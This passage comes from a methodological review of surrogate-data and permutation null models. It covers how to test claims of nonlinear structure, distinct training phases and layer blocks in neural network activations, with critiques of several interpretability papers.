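All the Fourier methods also assume that the process is stationary, meaning that it stays the same throughout. The review includes a linear series with one large external shock, much like a training run with a single loss spike. The IAAFT surrogates replaced the spike with many smaller spikes scattered along the series, and the test rejected the null at the 99% level because the process was not stationary, even though it was linear. A rejection alone therefore doesn't show whether the cause is nonlinearity or nonstationarity.

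Because IAAFT must match both the values and the spectrum, its iterations may introduce correlations between the phases. The surrogates would then contain some nonlinear structure of their own, making real structure harder to detect. *The Spectrum Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on forecasting, checks its IAAFT results against plain phase-randomised surrogates, which have no ranking step to cause such correlations.

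Very similar surrogates can also make a tiny error look significant. If IAAFT leaves the autocorrelation slightly wrong in every surrogate, and the surrogates barely vary, the data will lie outside their range. The review therefore recommends first comparing data and surrogates on a linear statistic, such as the autocorrelation at lag one. If the data differ significantly from the surrogates on that statistic, the surrogates are faulty.

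Neural networks pose a more basic difficulty because many activations can't be negative. The ReLU function, which many networks apply to their units, turns every negative number into zero, and most SAE features are zero on most tokens. We therefore know that the plain Gaussian null is false for such a series before testing it. AAFT and IAAFT don't fix this, because they require a rescaling that can be undone, and ReLU turns different negative numbers into the same zero.

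### Many channels at once

A layer has hundreds of units, each with its own series. Giving every unit independent random phases keeps each unit's autocorrelation but destroys the relations between units, so these surrogates suit a test of whether the units are coordinated at all. To test for coordination beyond the linear kind, the surrogates must also keep the correlations between units.

Prichard and Theiler found that this takes only a small change, which is to add the same random angle to every channel at each frequency. The cross-spectrum, which determines the correlation between channels j and k at every lag, is

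A_j A_k e^{i(φ_k − φ_j)}

where A is an amplitude and φ a phase at the given frequency. Only the difference between the two phases appears. If one unit's wave runs 40° ahead of another's, adding 110° to both leaves it 40° ahead.

They applied the method to 16 channels of brain recordings. The signal's estimated dimension was significantly lower for the data than for the surrogates, but in some cases the difference was only a few percent, which they called significant but not substantial.

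Shared phases also preserve the ordinary covariance between units, and therefore the share of variance along each principal component. If a researcher uses variance explained to support a claim that activations lie near a low-dimensional plane, every surrogate will have exactly the same value as the data. Testing that claim requires a null model that breaks the covariance.

Elsayed and Cunningham (2017), in *Structure in neural population recordings*, dealt with a different limitation, the assumption that the data are stationary. Neuroscientists often record many neurons under several experimental conditions, and the responses change as each trial unfolds. Their method arranges the data in a three-way table of neurons, conditions and times, then measures the means and three covariance matrices, one for each dimension of the table. It draws surrogates from the most random distribution with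 those means and covariances, which is Gaussian.

The covariance across times is a full matrix, so times 1 and 2 can be more strongly related than times 11 and 12. Phase randomisation would give both pairs the same correlation. Elsayed and Cunningham wanted to know whether patterns reported in the prefrontal and motor cortex were by-products of the means and the three covariances. A rejection implies that these features don't account for the pattern. The pattern could still reflect non-normal values, or correlations between particular neurons at particular times, which the three separate matrices don't record.

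### Shifts, blocks and mismatched pairs

Other surrogates keep stretches of the real series intact. A circular shift moves the whole series by a random number of places and wraps the end round to the beginning. This leaves the series unchanged apart from the seam, so it can't test a claim about one series alone, but it can test whether two series are related, for example whether a unit's activation follows some property of the text from token to token.

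Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*, compared four null models of this kind. They had recordings from 121 people listening to a story and measured how well features of the speech, reconstructed from brain activity, correlated with the real features. In windows of five seconds, the null models gave clearly different distributions for the loudness of the speech:

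- Shuffling gave correlations tightly packed around zero, because a rough shuffled series hardly correlates with a smooth one. Almost any real correlation would then look significant.
- Circular shifts gave a distribution whose mean wasn't zero, because small shifts left the two series partly aligned.
- Phase randomisation gave a broad, smooth distribution, but it destroyed sharp features such as the onsets of sounds.
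- Misalignment, which pairs the reconstruction with a real stretch of speech from another part of the story, gave a distribution without these defects.

Geirnaert and colleagues chose misalignment, but stressed that each method tests a different null hypothesis and none is best for everything. The equivalent in a language model is to pair activations from one document with labels from another. If activations and labels both drift with token position, the mismatched pairs share that drift, so the drift can't produce a false positive.

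Circular shifts also need a long series. The loudness of speech stays correlated for about 2.5 seconds, so 100 independent shifts require more than four minutes of recording. A 1,000-token text whose activations stay correlated for 50 tokens allows only 19 independent shifts, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.05.

Block shuffling cuts the series into blocks and puts them in random order. This preserves everything inside a block, including spikes and other features that phase randomisation destroys, but breaks the relations between distant blocks. The null hypothesis is that nothing in the series depends on values more than about one block away. Short blocks have the same fault as a plain shuffle, while long blocks leave few possible orders. Four blocks of 250 tokens can be arranged in only 24 ways. Shuffling also creates artificial jumps where blocks meet, which is a serious drawback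 when the claim concerns boundaries. *Spatially Masked Regression Reveals Local and Distributed Predictability in Electrophysiological Recordings* (2026) uses block shuffling alongside phase randomisation and IAAFT.

### Training steps

A loss curve falls during training, and its fluctuations usually shrink as it does. Phase-randomising the raw curve replaces the decline with large, slow waves, and the gap between the first and last loss also causes the end-point problem. The real curve will differ from every surrogate, but only because training reduced the loss.

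The analyst therefore has to remove the drift first. One option is to subtract a smooth trend, randomise what remains and add the trend back. The result depends on how flexible the trend is, because a very flexible one can absorb the sudden change being tested. Another option is to randomise the differences between successive values and sum them. The differences keep their mean, so each surrogate starts and ends at the same loss as the real run, although it may wander upward in between. Removing drift matters even more for trajectories through weight space, where a random walk can produce phantom oscillations.

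Differencing a series is safe with plain phase randomisation, because the differences of a linear Gaussian process also form a linear Gaussian process, but it can cause false rejections with AAFT or IAAFT. In one example from the review, Schreiber and Schmitz took exponentials of a linear Gaussian series, which their null hypothesis allows, and then took differences between values five steps apart. The differenced series rose slowly and fell fast, and the test rejected the null at the 99% level. If the rescaling is known, it should be undone before differencing, for example by taking logarithms of a loss that behaves like an exponential.

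Annealing can include the drift among its constraints. The review applies this to 1,500 daily returns on a German bond future, whose mean and variance changed over time. The surrogates matched the autocorrelation at lags of up to five days and the running mean and variance in 100-day windows. A time-asymmetry test with 19 surrogates found no further structure. The same constraints would suit a loss curve with shrinking fluctuations, provided the windows are longer than the transition being tested.

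### Token positions

Activations at nearby tokens are strongly related, and the relation extends over longer distances in deeper layers. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) found that in Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, the average dot product between a layer's activations at two positions falls more slowly with distance in deep layers than in early ones. A comparison with shuffled tokens could therefore make a deep layer appear to have more structure than an early one merely because its activations change more slowly across tokens.

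Phase randomisation removes that explanation, but it assumes that the relation between tokens is the same everywhere in the text. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that in two language models the autocorrelation changed with position in the text, and the activations occupied more dimensions as the text went on. A stationary surrogate showed almost no change in either. A test against phase-randomised activations might therefore reject the null only because the beginning of a text differs from the rest. Subtracting the average activation at each position removes a shared drift in the mean, but not the changes in autocorrelation or dimension. Those changes need shorter windows or covariance-matched surrogates.

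Another approach is to randomise the text and run the network on the result. This yields activations the network does produce, whereas phase-randomised activations may be impossible for it. *A Zipf-preserving, long-range correlated surrogate for written language and other symbolic sequences* (2026) describes artificial text that keeps the original's word frequencies and long-range correlations. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) applies similar reasoning to sequences of word embeddings. In the original text, visits to particular regions of meaning came in bursts, and neither a random permutation nor a surrogate matched on long-range memory reproduced this effect.

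Phase randomisation of a network's own activations is still rare. *FourierQK* (Zeris, 2026) applied it to a small transformer that predicts text one character at a time. The model filters its queries and keys by frequency along the text. These are the vectors that determine how strongly one position attends to another. Randomising the phases of the queries and keys in the trained model raised its loss from 1.498 to 3.159.

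This test is an ablation, although Zeris presents it as a standard surrogate test. It gives a single loss for each condition and no null distribution, so there is no p-value. It does show that the trained model depends on the phases, but any trained model may do badly when its internal signals differ from those it was trained with. Zeris also attributes 64% of the filtering's benefit to phase coherence, but the filtered model used for this test was slightly worse than ordinary attention, which had a loss of 1.474, so there was no benefit to attribute.

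### Layers

Depth is the hardest axis for these methods, because networks have so few layers. Twelve layers give a series of 12 values, which the Fourier transform splits into waves of 0 to 6 cycles. The wave with 0 cycles is the mean and has no phase. The wave with 6 cycles alternates between up and down at every layer, so it can only change sign. That leaves waves 1 to 5, with five free phases. In general, a real series of even length N has N/2 − 1 free phases:

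| Series | Length | Free phases |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of a small model | 12 | 5 |
| Layers of a larger model | 32 | 15 |
| Token positions in a text | 2,048 | 1,023 |

With five phases, random angles can still produce any number of surrogates, but these differ from one another only in those five angles. A large share of them may therefore resemble the data by chance, as in the worked example. Measuring more units doesn't help if the surrogates keep the correlations between units, because all 768 units in a layer of BERT would then share the same five random angles.

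Phase randomisation also makes two doubtful assumptions about layers. It treats them as a loop, which makes the last layer a neighbour of the first, and it assumes stationarity, which requires layers 1 and 2 to be related in the same way as layers 11 and 12. Covariance-matched surrogates, with layers replacing times and prompts replacing conditions, avoid both assumptions. They keep a full 12-by-12 covariance matrix, which a researcher can estimate well by running many prompts. But if the claim is that layers form blocks, that matrix may already contain the blocks, and the surrogates would then reproduce the structure under test.

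## Are phases of training distinct, or do they come from smooth drift?

Each training step changes a network's weights only slightly, so almost any quantity measured during training stays close to its recent values. Researchers often divide training into phases, but smooth drift can produce all three kinds of evidence they usually cite: a bend in a curve such as the loss, a turn in a low-dimensional picture of the network's path, or a boundary from a change-point algorithm, which cuts a series where its behaviour seems to change.

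### A random walk that turns halfway

A network's weights at one training step form a single point in a space with one dimension per weight, and training traces a path through that space. Researchers often draw this path using its first two principal components. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, calculated what the drawing looks like for a random walk, which adds an independent random step to its position each time. Their argument covers a walk of n steps in a space with many more than n dimensions:

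1. In so many dimensions, independent steps are almost exactly at right angles to one another. If each step has length 1, the dot product of the positions at times s and t is just the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of s and t.
2. Principal component analysis depends only on these dot products, once the average position is subtracted. For a long walk, component k follows a cosine over time, cos(πkt/n), which completes k half-cycles.
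3. Taking differences between successive positions shrinks this cosine by a factor of about πk/n. Adding up steps does the reverse and enlarges it by n/(πk). Independent steps have equal variance at every frequency, so the variance along component k is proportional to n²/(π²k²).
4. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... sums to π²/6, so component k has this share of the total variance:

ρ_k = 6 / (π²k²)

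The first component therefore accounts for 61% of the variance, the second for 15% and the third for 7%. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein report that the first two account for about 80% together, but their formula gives 76%. They correctly report about 95% for the first 12 components and about 99% for the first 66. An intermediate formula in the paper uses the total variance before the average position is subtracted, which would make the shares sum to a third. The final formula avoids this error because it is scaled so that the shares sum to 1. It closely matched a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions.

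Plotting one cosine against another gives a Lissajous curve. Here, the first component moves steadily from one end of its range to the other, while the second goes out and comes back. Plotted together, they form a parabola that turns exactly halfway through the walk. In a training run, this parabola could easily be mistaken for two phases, especially since the two components explain 76% of the variance.

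Training also pulls the weights towards low loss. A simple way to model this is to shrink the position by a fraction α before each random step. The distance from the starting point grows like that of a free random walk for about 1/(α(2 − α)) steps, then levels off. With α = 0.01, it levels off after roughly 50 steps, at a distance of about 7. The curve has an obvious bend even though the same rule applies at every step.

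Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared these processes with two trained models. One was a linear classifier trained for 10,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Early in training its path was more directed than a random walk, and by the middle it resembled a walk with a pull. The other was ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million weights, trained for 150,000 steps on the larger ImageNet collection. The variance of its path fell from one component to the next much as a random walk's does, except that the first component had a larger share, especially near the end of training. This suggests that the weights drifted steadily in one direction with a random walk around that drift.

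The comparison was visual, with no p-value. It also doesn't show that training is aimless, since the ResNet reached 71% accuracy on images it hadn't seen. *the purposeful drunkard*, a LessWrong post about the same illusion, goes too far in treating a random walk as a sign that a network isn't learning, because a network can learn a great deal while its path looks like a random walk in this kind of plot.

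### Phantom oscillations and real turns

Neuroscientists have run into the same problem. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Shinn's 2023 paper on phantom oscillations, which are wave-like principal components found in data that does not oscillate. These components arise when signals are smooth in time or space, or when similar signals are shifted relative to one another. Each component has its own frequency, and the slower waves explain more of the variance.

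Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) had to consider this possibility in *From Neurons to Neutrons* because their networks seemed to arrange numbers in a helix. The networks predicted properties of atomic nuclei using a learned vector for each number of protons and each number of neutrons, so the smoothness would run along these numbers instead of along training steps. The researchers gave two reasons to think the pattern was real. The networks kept most of their accuracy when only a few principal components remained, and the components showed features that noise shouldn't produce, including a split between even and odd proton numbers.

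The second reason is stronger. If the vectors changed smoothly with proton number, a few components could still hold most of the information needed to predict a smoothly varying property. But smooth change would place neighbouring numbers close together, so it can't explain why a network groups 50 with 52 instead of 51. This grouping supports the even-odd split more than the helix. One could test the helix by comparing it with surrogate vectors that vary just as smoothly.

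Independent evidence can also support a turn in a training path. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. When the training data contained an intermediate number of rules, the network's path first approached a method that also works on new rules, then turned towards memorising the rules in the training data.

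Carroll and colleagues warn that such turns can be Lissajous curves. They trust this one only because the loss on new rules reached its minimum at the same point. That minimum came at step 9,200 with 64 rules and step 34,400 with 512, in runs of 150,000 steps. An ordinary random walk would turn at the same point regardless of the number of rules. They also found that the plot looked rather different with evenly spaced checkpoints than with logarithmically spaced ones, so a turn's position depends partly on the choice of checkpoints.

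### Why change-point tests find changes in drift

A typical change-point algorithm fits a constant mean to each segment, treats the residuals as independent noise, and adds a cut wherever this improves the fit enough. Assuming independence makes it greatly overstate the evidence for cuts in a smooth series.

If each value has a correlation φ with the one before, and the correlation fades geometrically with distance, the variance of a long segment's mean is about (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) times the variance given by the formula for independent values. For φ = 0.9 this factor is 19, so the true standard error is 4.4 times the assumed one. A test for a difference between two segments that is meant to have a 5% false-positive rate would then have a rate of about 65%. This assumes the cut between segments was chosen in advance, and searching for the best cut raises the rate further.

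A random walk has no fixed mean. If we cut a one-dimensional walk of n unit-variance steps in the middle, the difference between the means of its halves has a standard deviation of about √(n/3). The formula for independent values gives a standard error of about √(1/3). The difference is therefore typically around √n standard errors, or 10 for 100 checkpoints and 32 for 1,000, so saving more checkpoints makes the false boundary look more certain.

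*The Ignition Index* (2026) applies a change-point algorithm called PELT to 19 checkpoints of the language model Pythia-410M, using an index fitted to how probe accuracy changes across layers. PELT placed a boundary at step 256, where the mean rose from 39.6 to 66.0. Nine checkpoints come before the boundary and ten from it onward, and the best single cut in a steady rise would fall in the same place. The index stayed between about 40 and 55 before the boundary, so a steady rise doesn't describe it well, but a random walk could easily produce that pattern. Most of the checkpoints are also at doubling step numbers, so a quantity that grew by the same amount at every training step would look flat for most of this series and then rise sharply.

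Hidden Markov models have a similar weakness. They assign each checkpoint to one of several hidden states and assume that measurements within a state are independent, so they may need several states to fit a smoothly drifting series well. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) fitted a five-state model to weight statistics from ten training runs at each of five model sizes. In the smallest models, with 14 million parameters, the average boundaries fell at steps 5,000, 38,000, 72,000 and 108,000 of 143,000. After the first boundary, each state lasted between 33,000 and 36,000 steps, about what we'd expect from cutting smooth drift into equal slices. The boundaries in some larger models are less evenly spaced.

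In two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters, the model went back to an earlier state, which steady drift in one direction wouldn't cause. The same two runs had loss spikes and unusually poor final accuracy.

Defining phase transitions by a fixed threshold doesn't show that training has distinct phases. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026) counts a "phase transition" when a measure of how well a network separates image classes changes by more than a set amount from one epoch to the next. On the CIFAR-100 image set, the count helped predict accuracy even after allowing for network depth. On CIFAR-10, depth alone was a somewhat better predictor. But a count of large fluctuations could predict accuracy even if none of them were transitions between distinct states.

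### Which null fits a training run

A commenter on *the purposeful drunkard* suggested permuting the data and repeating the principal component analysis. If this shuffles the time points separately in each dimension, the surrogates have no dependence between time points, and even a pure random walk would look structured compared with them. A better null for a single curve is a random walk with drift, made by randomising the differences between successive checkpoints and summing them, as described above for loss curves. The analyst can either shuffle the differences or randomly flip the sign of each one's deviation from their mean. A suitable test statistic is the largest improvement in fit that the change-point search finds.

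Random signs are better when steps shrink during training, because they keep each step's size in its original place. Neither version preserves correlations between successive differences, so phase randomisation or block shuffling is more suitable when those matter. A constant drift also doesn't fit most loss curves, which fall quickly at first and slowly later, so the null might be rejected simply because learning slows down.

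*Progressive Cramming* (2026) compares paths in many dimensions with random-walk surrogates, though its paths come from compressing tokens, not from training a network. Each surrogate keeps the sizes of the real path's jumps but shuffles their order and points each in a random direction. With models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, the real paths needed slightly fewer components than the surrogates to explain 99% of the variance. With Llama-3.1-8B they needed more, 82.8 on average against 51.3. The paper attributes the excess to organised structure. But a random walk with a pull towards a centre also spreads its variance over more components than a free walk does, so such a pull could explain the excess.

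Other nulls compare separate runs. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) tests how long a slightly perturbed copy of a run keeps fluctuating with the original. It removes the trend within each time window, then circularly shifts the copy 250 times to get a null distribution for the correlation. Circular shifts test how two series are related, so this null does not test whether either run has phases.

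| Null model | Keeps | What a rejection could still reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk with constant drift | Average rate of change and step sizes | Learning that gradually slows |
| Own jump sizes in random directions | The set of jump sizes | Steady drift or a pull towards a centre |
| Circular shifts between runs | Each run's fluctuations | Influences that both runs share |

Retraining with other random seeds shows whether a boundary between phases appears in only one run. A boundary that appears at the same step in every run could still come from smooth drift that all the runs share, or from their common learning-rate schedule.

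*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) describes four phases in how similar Pythia models trained from different seeds are. Similarity hardly changes until about step 16, then rises sharply, falls between steps 256 and 2,000, and slowly recovers. The loss falls throughout, so the loss curve doesn't show these reversals. The recovery starts as in-context learning, the ability to use information in the prompt, begins to improve, and the paper suggests that induction heads may be responsible. But van der Wal and colleagues note that the learning rate also finishes its initial rise at around step 2,000 in these models, so timing alone can't show whether the recovery comes from induction heads or the learning rate schedule.

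### Jumps that come from the metric

A curve can also bend because of how a researcher scores the model. Schaeffer and colleagues argued this in 2023 about "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model's accuracy on each token rises from 80% to 95% to 99%, and errors are independent, its score rises from 11% to 60% to 90%, so a modest improvement per token looks like a sudden jump in ability. The same arithmetic applies to successive checkpoints of one model.

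In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice of metric fully explains emergent capabilities. They trained small transformers on addition from hundreds of random seeds, then gave them longer problems than any in training. At many model sizes, the runs formed two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer.

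As models got larger, the share of successful runs rose gradually in most cases. But the most common score jumped when successful runs became the majority. A researcher who trained one model at each size could therefore see a sudden breakthrough or a smooth rise, depending on the seed.

Zhao and colleagues also found two groups of runs in a larger model. They reinitialised the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters, using 80 different seeds, then continued training on data that was 10% multiple-choice questions. Hartigan's dip test, whose null is the best-fitting single-peaked distribution, rejected that null for the loss at p < 0.001. Much of the split seems to concern answer format, since the lower group scored near 0% by failing to give valid multiple-choice answers.

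These experiments weaken the claim that jumps come only from how models are scored, but they compare finished models. Finished models could fall into two groups even if every run acquired the ability gradually.

### Induction heads and developmental stages

Olsson and colleagues (2022) reported that induction heads form abruptly early in training and argued that they are mainly responsible for in-context learning. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) investigated what determines when these heads form. They showed models a random sequence of tokens twice and measured how much each head, during the second pass, attended to the token that had followed the current token in the first. They fitted straight line segments to this attention score over training and took the first point where two segments met as the emergence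 point.

Such a fit has corners even if the curve is perfectly smooth, so a corner isn't evidence of a sudden change. It is more informative to see what moves it. Aoyama and colleagues found that the number of updates before emergence depended on the batch size B (how many sequences the model sees per update) and the context size C (how many tokens each sequence has):

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

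With a context of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates for a batch of 16 and 780 for a batch of 512. Model size made no significant difference. Six of the configurations were run with three seeds each, and their emergence points varied little between seeds. This regularity doesn't rule out smooth drift, because larger batches could speed up a gradual process.

A second experiment tested the proposed mechanism more directly. Induction heads copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the same token, so they should be useful only if pairs of tokens recur. Aoyama and colleagues varied the proportion of text chunks with repeated pairs while keeping batch and context size fixed. With fewer repetitions, the score rose more slowly, and when only 30% of chunks had repeated pairs, the heads didn't form. The emergence point showed no significant relation to repetition, but the correlation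 was −0.64 across only a few settings, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect on timing.

They then trained 60 models on artificial text based on real word-pair statistics. The heads formed only if repeated pairs were common and reliable enough. Together, these experiments are better evidence of a distinct mechanism than any bend in the curve, because they prevented the change by removing what the mechanism needs.

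Hoogland and colleagues (2024) proposed a more general way to find stages, using the local learning coefficient, which is roughly an effective count of a network's parameters. The coefficient is lower when the weights can move in many directions without changing the loss much. They placed stage boundaries where its curve levelled off or turned. A smoothed random walk also levels off and turns, so these boundaries need support from other measurements.

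*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) gives mixed support for distinct phases. The induction circuit in a small language model develops over the third and fourth stages, which meet at step 8,500. Scores for induction heads and in-context learning change mostly in the fourth stage. But a measure of how strongly the induction heads read from the heads that supply them with the previous token rises gradually from about step 2,000, and only its slope changes at step 8,500. The circuit's parts therefore start connecting well before its behaviour changes much.

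### From a bend to a mechanism

Small artificial tasks let researchers compare a network with known strategies. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences in which each state depends only on the one before. Each sequence followed a transition rule drawn from a fixed set. The researchers could calculate the best prediction for each of four strategies exactly, so they could see which one a network was using at any time.

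With many rules in the set, the networks first predicted from how often each state appeared in the sequence, then switched abruptly to counting which state followed which. With few rules, they memorised the rules instead and moved gradually from using single states to using pairs. Their attention patterns changed along with their predictions. The same analysis found one abrupt transition and one gradual one, which makes it less likely that the method creates jumps.

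Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested ordinary language models on sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone. The model should answer "Mary", but early in training, Pythia models prefer the repeated name, John. In the 160-million-parameter model, accuracy fell to 32%, below the 50% expected from guessing, while the general language-modelling loss continued to improve. The dip appeared in all nine further runs they examined, with a mean low point of 27.7%. They also chose the low point using one set of names and found it at the same checkpoint with another set, so the dip wasn't just a result of picking the lowest point on a noisy curve.

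Dahiya and Blondin then replaced the activation at the second "John" with random numbers. At the low point, this raised the model's preference for the correct name (the difference between the two names' output scores) from −0.75 to +0.17. At the end of training, it lowered the preference from 3.79 to −0.34. The activation had changed from harmful to necessary, which would be hard to infer from the accuracy curve.

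They traced part of the recovery to an attention head that suppresses the repeated name in the finished model. Copying the head's final weights into the early model produced between 35% and 68% of the total improvement across three model sizes. The head's attention to the repeated name and its suppressing effect both grew while accuracy recovered. The early and late models therefore work differently, even though one mechanism did not replace the other at a single step.

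## Do layers fall into blocks?

Activations usually drift smoothly across a network's layers, so neighbouring layers are similar and any run of them can look like a block. Smooth drift across training causes the same problem.

Researchers often look for blocks by measuring the similarity of every pair of layers and plotting the results as a heatmap. A run of similar layers appears as a bright square on the diagonal. Two recent papers on image-processing models, *Loop to Look Better* (2026) and *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer* (2026), treat such squares as phases of computation. Both also report a further test, which matters because the squares alone are weak evidence.

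### How smooth change makes squares

A common similarity score is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, calculate the basic version as follows:

1. Run the same m inputs through the network and record the activations at both layers.
2. For each layer, take the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs. This gives an m-by-m table, K for one layer and L for the other.
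3. Subtract the row and column means from each table.
4. Multiply the matching entries of the two tables, add up the products and divide by (m − 1)². The result is HSIC(K, L), the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion.
5. Rescale it so that the score lies between 0 and 1:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

CKA therefore measures whether inputs that have similar activations in one layer also have similar activations in the other. Rotating a layer's activations or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the CKA value, and the layers can have different widths.

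Suppose a network has 12 layers, and two layers that are d steps apart have a similarity of 0.9^d. The same rule applies at every depth, so there is no boundary between blocks. But if we cut the network in the middle, the average similarity is 0.79 between layers in the same half and 0.55 between layers in different halves. An algorithm that looks for the largest gap between these two averages will choose this cut, even though layers 6 and 7, on either side of it, have a similarity of 0.9, like every other pair of neighbours.

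Residual connections can also make one part of the heatmap brighter than the rest. Suppose each layer adds a vector of the same length to the residual stream, in an independent random direction. If we ignore the starting embedding, the stream is a random walk like those described above for training. The cosine similarity between its positions after s and t layers is √(s/t) when s is smaller than t, so layers 1 and 5 have a similarity of 0.45, while layers 8 and 12 have a similarity of 0.82. The later layers form a bright square even though every layer adds the same kind of random update.

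### A block that came from a few images

The best-known block structure comes from ResNets, an older kind of image-recognition network. Nguyen and colleagues trained ResNets of many depths and widths on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with ten random seeds for each design. As the networks got deeper or wider, a large bright square appeared in the later layers. Narrower networks also developed one when trained on fewer images, so the block seemed to depend on a network's size relative to its data.

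The block also depended on a single principal component, and it nearly vanished when Nguyen and colleagues removed the first component from the activations. CKA weights each pair of components by the product of their variances, so one large component can determine most of the score. For example, suppose two layers share a component with half the variance in each, and the other half is spread evenly over 50 components that the layers don't share. Their CKA is 0.25/0.255, or about 0.98.

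*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, a follow-up by Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), traced this component to a few images that scored orders of magnitude above the median on it, while most scored low. In one network these images had blue backgrounds, and in another trained from a different seed they had white ones. A plain blue image activated the first network's layers more strongly than the photographs did.

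The team then excluded the most dominant 10% of images from the similarity analysis, without changing the networks. The block disappeared in all three training runs they examined, and in one run excluding 1% was enough. Versions of CKA with other kernels gave the same result. The original heatmap therefore mostly reflected how the network handled a few images with a particular background.

However, the layers in the block were partly redundant. In the 2020 study, deleting layers from the middle stage of a network with a block hardly changed its accuracy, while similar deletions did more harm in networks without one. This is better evidence of redundancy because it comes from changing the network. It still doesn't show that the block causes the redundancy, since a network too large for its data could develop both.

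In language models, the equivalent of the dominant images is the token that marks the start of a text. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that this token's activation vector can become thousands of times longer in the middle layers than in earlier ones. A layer's activations then vary almost entirely along one direction, and their entropy, a measure of how many directions they span, falls close to zero.

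When the researchers removed the first MLP layer's contribution to this one token in LLaMA3 8B, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, which is good evidence that the long vector causes the compression. They propose that language models mix information in the first fifth of their layers, compress it until about 85% of the way through, and refine it at the end. But if a single token produces most of the middle phase, we may learn little about the other tokens from a similarity matrix that includes it, so it's worth recomputing the matrix without that token.

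### Width, sample size and permutation nulls

CKA also depends on a layer's width and on the number of inputs. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that two unrelated representations get a positive score, which rises roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the width and n the number of inputs. For independent features of equal variance, their result implies an average of about d/(n + d):

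| Width | 256 inputs | 1,024 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 4,096 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so their baseline is usually lower. Gröger and colleagues estimate it with a permutation null, which shuffles the inputs of one representation so that its rows no longer match those of the other. They place a threshold τ at the 95th percentile of the real score and 200 shuffled ones, then calculate a calibrated score:

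calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative

A second bias arises when researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, and so more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply each shuffle to all layers of a model at once, recompute the score for every pair and again take the highest.

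They used this method to recheck a claim that vision and language models become more alike as the language models improve. After calibration, the correlation between language ability and CKA fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a score based on whether two models give an input the same nearest neighbours. The baseline for that score is only k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n inputs, regardless of width.

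*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) disputes the CKA result. In the LLaMA family, calibrating the maximum over layers changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. Comparing fixed layers instead, at mid-depth or at the end, preserved the trend's sign. The threshold for the maximum varies from model to model, so subtracting it can create or reverse a trend. A permutation test can give a valid p-value for each pair of models without making the calibrated scores comparable across pairs.

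This null also can't test for blocks. Two layers of the same network process the same inputs, so nearly every pair will be more similar than it would be with shuffled inputs, whether or not there is a boundary between them. Calibration only removes the part of the brightness that comes from width and sample size. The 2020 and 2022 ResNet studies used an unbiased estimate of HSIC that already corrects for this, so width alone doesn't explain their blocks. When the inputs are tokens, the shuffle should keep each text's tokens together, because tokens from the same text aren't exchangeable.

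### From similar layers to interchangeable ones

Two layers can have similar activations and still compute different functions. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, tested whether this happens in vision transformers, which are transformers that process images. They measured the cosine similarity between layers and used an algorithm to cut the network into blocks of similar layers. They then replaced each block with a single layer that runs several times, and trained these layers to reproduce the original activations at every depth. On DINOv2, a large vision model, the replacement kept 96% of the original's linear-probe accuracy with two such layers and 98% with three.

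This shows that the network's computation can be compressed, but a smoothly changing network might also compress well wherever it is cut. Comparing the chosen cuts with random ones tests whether the location of the boundaries matters. On a smaller network, the chosen cuts often beat the average of ten random partitions by more than one standard deviation. This is modest evidence, because about one in six random partitions would do as well if their scores were normally distributed.

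The team also swapped layers in DINOv2. Replacing a layer with another from the same block preserved accuracy, while using one from a different block made the model collapse. But layers in the same block also tend to be closer together, and a distant layer might be a poor substitute even if the network changed smoothly. A fairer test would compare swaps within a block to swaps across a block boundary over the same distance.

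### Stages in language models

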